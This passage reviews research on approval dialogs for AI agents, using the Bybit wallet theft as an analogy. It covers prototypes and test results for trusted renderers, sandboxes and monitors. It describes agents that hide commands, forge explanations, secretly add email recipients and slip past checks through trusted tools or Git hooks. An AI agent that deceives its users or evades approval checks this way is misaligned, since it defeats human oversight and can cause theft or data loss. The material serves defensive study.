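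Bybit's signers saw a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said everyone had seen the correct address. The instruction they signed actually replaced the program controlling the wallet, which let the attackers empty it.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the altered code swapped the transaction just before signing and restored the original details afterwards. This was a representation mismatch, because the signers were shown a different transaction from the one they signed. Binding the approval to the action would not have helped, because the signatures already covered the harmful instruction and the blockchain ran it as signed.

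The signers could have spotted the swap on their hardware wallets only if the screens were readable. Rivas and colleagues infer from comparable devices that some would have shown the real transaction's fields but left the crucial part encoded. Other devices would have required "blind signing", where the owner approves without a readable display. One visible clue was that the operation type changed from 0 to 1, but even that might not have seemed suspicious, because Bybit had approved a legitimate operation of the same type in January.

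An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the device. That mistake would have been hard to avoid. According to Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), a careful signer has to check the transaction on one computer, compare its digest with the one on the hardware wallet, and repeat the check on another computer. Few people would do this for every routine transfer.

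Safe now rejects a proposed transaction if the signature doesn't match it. This catches the swap after someone has signed, but doesn't make the device's screen easier to read. Trail of Bits recommends a standard for displaying transactions in readable form. Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet program that allowed only ordinary transfers, which a device can describe clearly. Similarly, an agent tool that only sends payments is much easier to describe than a shell.

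### Weng's four conditions

In June 2026, Weng adapted the signing rule to agents and called the result "Consent Integrity". With agents, unlike wallets, the component that usually writes the description is the one under attack, and the real action may be a low-level or disguised command that means little to the user. Weng considers a wallet transaction easy to understand after some decoding, but the Bybit theft shows that this isn't always true.

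The ideal version has four conditions, which must hold for every action with serious consequences.

| Condition | What it requires | In Weng's prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | A trusted component writes the dialog from the action itself | Built, but relies on an assumed way to intercept every action |
| Faithfulness | The dialog includes every fact that matters for security, even if the command hides it | Built, within the limits of what the software can analyse |
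| Trusted path | The agent can't draw over the dialog or answer it | Assumed |
| Binding | No other action runs under the approval | Built, but relies on the same assumed interception |

The facts that matter include whether the action contacts outside servers, runs downloaded code, reads passwords or keys, deletes anything irreversibly, gains extra privileges, or writes outside the project.

No software can find all these facts in every action, so Weng defines a weaker version relative to *D*, the software that analyses the action. To keep any harmful action from looking safe, the dialog must include every relevant fact that *D* can reliably extract, and it must warn that an action is uninspectable or high-risk if *D* can't classify it.

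An analyser could meet this standard by marking every command uninspectable, which would make it useless. The standard therefore makes sense only alongside a measure of how often the analyser interrupts harmless work.

### How the prototype examines a command

Weng's prototype is about 500 lines of Python. Its design works as follows:

1. An interception layer stops the action before it runs. Weng did not build this layer, which would need support from the operating system. In the tests, a small program played the part of a compromised agent.
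2. The analyser removes padding and decodes any hidden text, repeating this if one encoding contains another.
3. If the command runs a local script, the analyser reads the script too. Antigravity's dialog in Straiker's test lacked this step.
4. The analyser checks where files came from. It remembers its verdict on files the agent wrote, and treats running a downloaded file as running code from the network.
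5. If it finds a danger or can't inspect the action, the renderer writes a dialog with the facts or a warning. Other actions run without a prompt.
6. After approval, the prototype compares a digest of the action with the approved one and refuses any mismatch.

The analysis averaged 0.056 milliseconds per command. Weng expects the missing parts, including a dialog that the agent can't interfere with, to take much longer.

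### One list that causes both kinds of error

Weng's most useful tests used examples that other people had collected. GTFOBins is a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix tools, for instance to read protected files or send data elsewhere. Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands.

| Result | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with a stated danger | 405 | 30.5% |
| Flagged as uninspectable | 792 | 59.5% |
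| Passed silently | 133 | 10.0% |

The prototype flagged 90% of the abuses, but for about two-thirds of those its only warning was that it could not interpret the command. A user who needs to finish a task may well approve the request despite that warning.

A silent pass is a harmful action that a checking tool lets through without a warning or prompt. All 133 silent passes used tools on the prototype's trust list. These tools can run without a prompt unless the analyser finds a danger. Of the 133 passes, 85 wrote to temporary folders, 19 wrote project files that could do harm only in a later step, and eight were basic operations such as creating a folder. The other 21 exploited features that the analyser didn't recognise, such as a text viewer's ability to start another program. Some of the 133 may be harmless on their own, but Weng considers 10% the figure to trust.

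The second test used 28,798 examples of normal commands from tldr-pages, a public guide to command-line tools. The prototype marked 87.0% of them uninspectable, mostly because their tools weren't on the trust list. In total, it would have interrupted the user for 95.9% of the commands, including some that are dangerous, such as those that delete files.

The prototype therefore interrupted a larger share of normal commands than of known abuses, so a user could not tell from a prompt alone whether an attack was under way. A stated danger is a better sign of an attack, since it appeared for 30.5% of the abuses and about 9% of the normal commands.

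A developer might see fewer prompts than these figures suggest. The guide covers 6,503 tools, many of them rarely used, while a developer may spend most of the day with a few trusted ones. Weng did not test the prototype on anyone's actual work.

Both errors depend on the trust list. If Weng removed a text viewer from the list, the prototype would catch abuses of that viewer but also interrupt people who just wanted to read a file. Adding tools would reduce interruptions but cause more silent passes. Better analysis can help without changing the list. Weng cut silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%, partly by detecting more writes outside the project and more ways to read passwords, but doesn't report how this affected prompts for normal commands.

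The prototype did much better on 22 attacks that Weng wrote. It fully explained 17, marked five uninspectable and passed none silently. This result is weaker evidence because Weng also wrote the analyser, so the tests mostly contain tricks Weng had already considered. An earlier version also had no silent passes on Weng's own tests, yet it missed common abuses of trusted tools. And with only 22 attacks, a tool that missed 10% at random would still have about a one-in-ten chance of catching them all.

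### Effects that don't appear in the command

Even a completely accurate description of a command may leave out what it causes other programs to do. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested this in Claude Code without an attacker or injected text. The permission covered one exact `git commit` command, which records changes to a project. The project had a hook, a script that Git runs automatically, and it added every changed file to the commit.

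In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included a change that the permission didn't cover under Wang's rules. This shows that the right command can run unaltered and still do more than a user would expect from reading it. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary projects, because Wang planted the hook.

Wang also built a check that tied each approval to details such as the agent, session, tool and arguments. It made no significant difference here, because all these details were correct. A renderer could look for Git hooks, but other programs have their own ways of starting scripts, and each would need a separate check.

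### Working versions for browsers and phones

Two later projects built parts Weng had only assumed. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) added a trusted renderer to a working browser agent. Before the agent submits a form, ordinary code reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form itself, including fields the page hides. The browser then shows these details outside the web page, where the page can't change them.

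In one test, a button labelled "Save draft" sent a payment of 5,000 to a stranger. An ordinary confirmation repeated the button's label. The new card, written from the real action, showed the payment, the recipient and the amount, and warned that the user hadn't asked for them.

The researchers ran 293 trials with five language models. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time without confirmations, 72% with ordinary ones and never with the card. The agent completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without confirmations.

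These results come from simulated users. In the trials with the card, the simulated user refused everything the browser marked as high-risk. The perfect score therefore shows that the browser detected the attacks, but doesn't show whether people would refuse them. Like any browser confirmation, the card can't show what happens on the website's server.

Kodathala and colleagues built a system that keeps the renderer on a separate machine and shows the dialog on the user's phone. The dialog lists every recipient in its title, makes invisible characters visible, and puts the agent's explanation in a closed box marked as untrusted. After the user approves, the system runs its own stored copy of the action.

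The dialogs were tested on 15 language models, since some products already let a model decide on approvals. In one case, the user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added an outsider as a recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, but refused it when they saw the dialog written from the real action.

Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% of harmful requests based on the agent's description and 98% based on the trusted dialog. They refused 16% of harmless requests with the trusted dialog and none with the agent's description. Most of the harmless requests were refused because the test emails contained placeholder text instead of a real message. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

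Few toolkits for building agents include such renderers yet. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten and found that only OpenClaw supplied a dialog that limited length and made invisible characters visible. They didn't examine Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

### When a truthful dialog is misunderstood

An accurate dialog doesn't help a user who ignores its facts and believes the agent's explanation instead. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who always did this. Attacks with forged explanations succeeded 54% of the time, whether or not the rest of the dialog was trustworthy. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%.

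These percentages depend on how the researchers assumed a person would behave. The 15 language models made almost the same decisions with or without the explanation. Still, a label saying "untrusted" may not be enough for people, and hiding the explanation until the user asks for it seems like a sensible default.

A user can also read accurate facts without seeing why they matter. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers answered 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly after seeing a short description. The score rose to 67.9% when the dialog showed the exact tool and arguments, and to 81.7% when it also explained how earlier steps contributed to the result. A renderer that examines only the current action can't provide that explanation.

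Hossain and colleagues designed a monitor that records which files the agent used to make other files, without relying on the agent's account. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. Users would get no warning about the 13 it missed. The researchers also caution that a confident but wrong explanation could mislead people.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, this reduced the attack runs that caused harm from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. When software can detect that an action breaks the user's instructions, blocking it is probably better than relying on the user to read a clearer dialog.

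Users may misunderstand a dialog, which is a good reason not to rely on dialogs alone. It is still worth making them accurate, because a careful user can act on an accurate dialog.

### Simpler measures and the attacks they stop

Developers can prevent some of these attacks without a complete trusted renderer. The table covers measures that Checkmarx recommends or discusses, along with confirmation on a second device.

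| Measure | What it helps to stop | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralising formatting marks and invisible characters | False boxes in the dialog, and commands hidden by invisible text | A false description in ordinary words |
| Limiting length | Padding that pushes a command out of view | A short encoded command, or a false description |
| Separating a program from its arguments | An extra command hidden among the arguments | A script with a harmless name |
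| Checking the summary against the action | A false one-line description | A command that the checker can't interpret |
| Confirming on a second device | Malware that changes or answers a dialog on the computer | A false or unreadable description sent to the device |
| Running the agent in a sandbox | Damage outside the files and servers the agent may use | Harm within those limits, or after the user lifts them |

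Neutralising hidden characters takes little effort, but some developers still have to add this step themselves. Kodathala and colleagues tested the standard MCP software for asking users a question. A message with 400 blank characters reached the receiving program unchanged, so that program had to deal with them. MCP's guidance is to use a different method for sensitive requests.

Checking the summary is harder. Checkmarx suggests comparing it with the actual operation and looking for suspicious patterns, but warns that such checks can block legitimate work and that attackers may learn to avoid them.

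In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, confirming an action on a second device, a phone, worked no better than using a trusted dialog on the same computer. However, the attacker never controlled the computer's display, which is the situation where a phone should help most. Their phone system also has a weakness that recalls the Bybit theft. The phone signs the approval, but a web page shows the user what they are approving, so someone who changed that page could show one action and obtain a signature for another.

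Only the sandbox limits the damage without depending on the user's answer. If it had blocked access to the login file in Wiz's test, the agent could not have added the attacker's key, even after the user approved the edit. It could also limit what a Git hook does, if the hook runs inside the sandbox.

Claude Code showed far fewer dialogs when it ran commands in a sandbox, so Checkmarx's doubts about the usefulness of sandboxed coding agents seem too pessimistic for routine work. But an agent may still need to download software, publish code or send a message, which can all require access outside the sandbox.

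Those requests are easier to describe accurately than a whole shell command. The sandbox can detect that a program is trying to contact a certain server or change a certain file, even if nobody can tell what the rest of the program does. A trusted renderer can then name the server or file in the dialog. The user still has to decide whether it belongs in the task, and an attacker may try to send stolen data through a server the user has already allowed.
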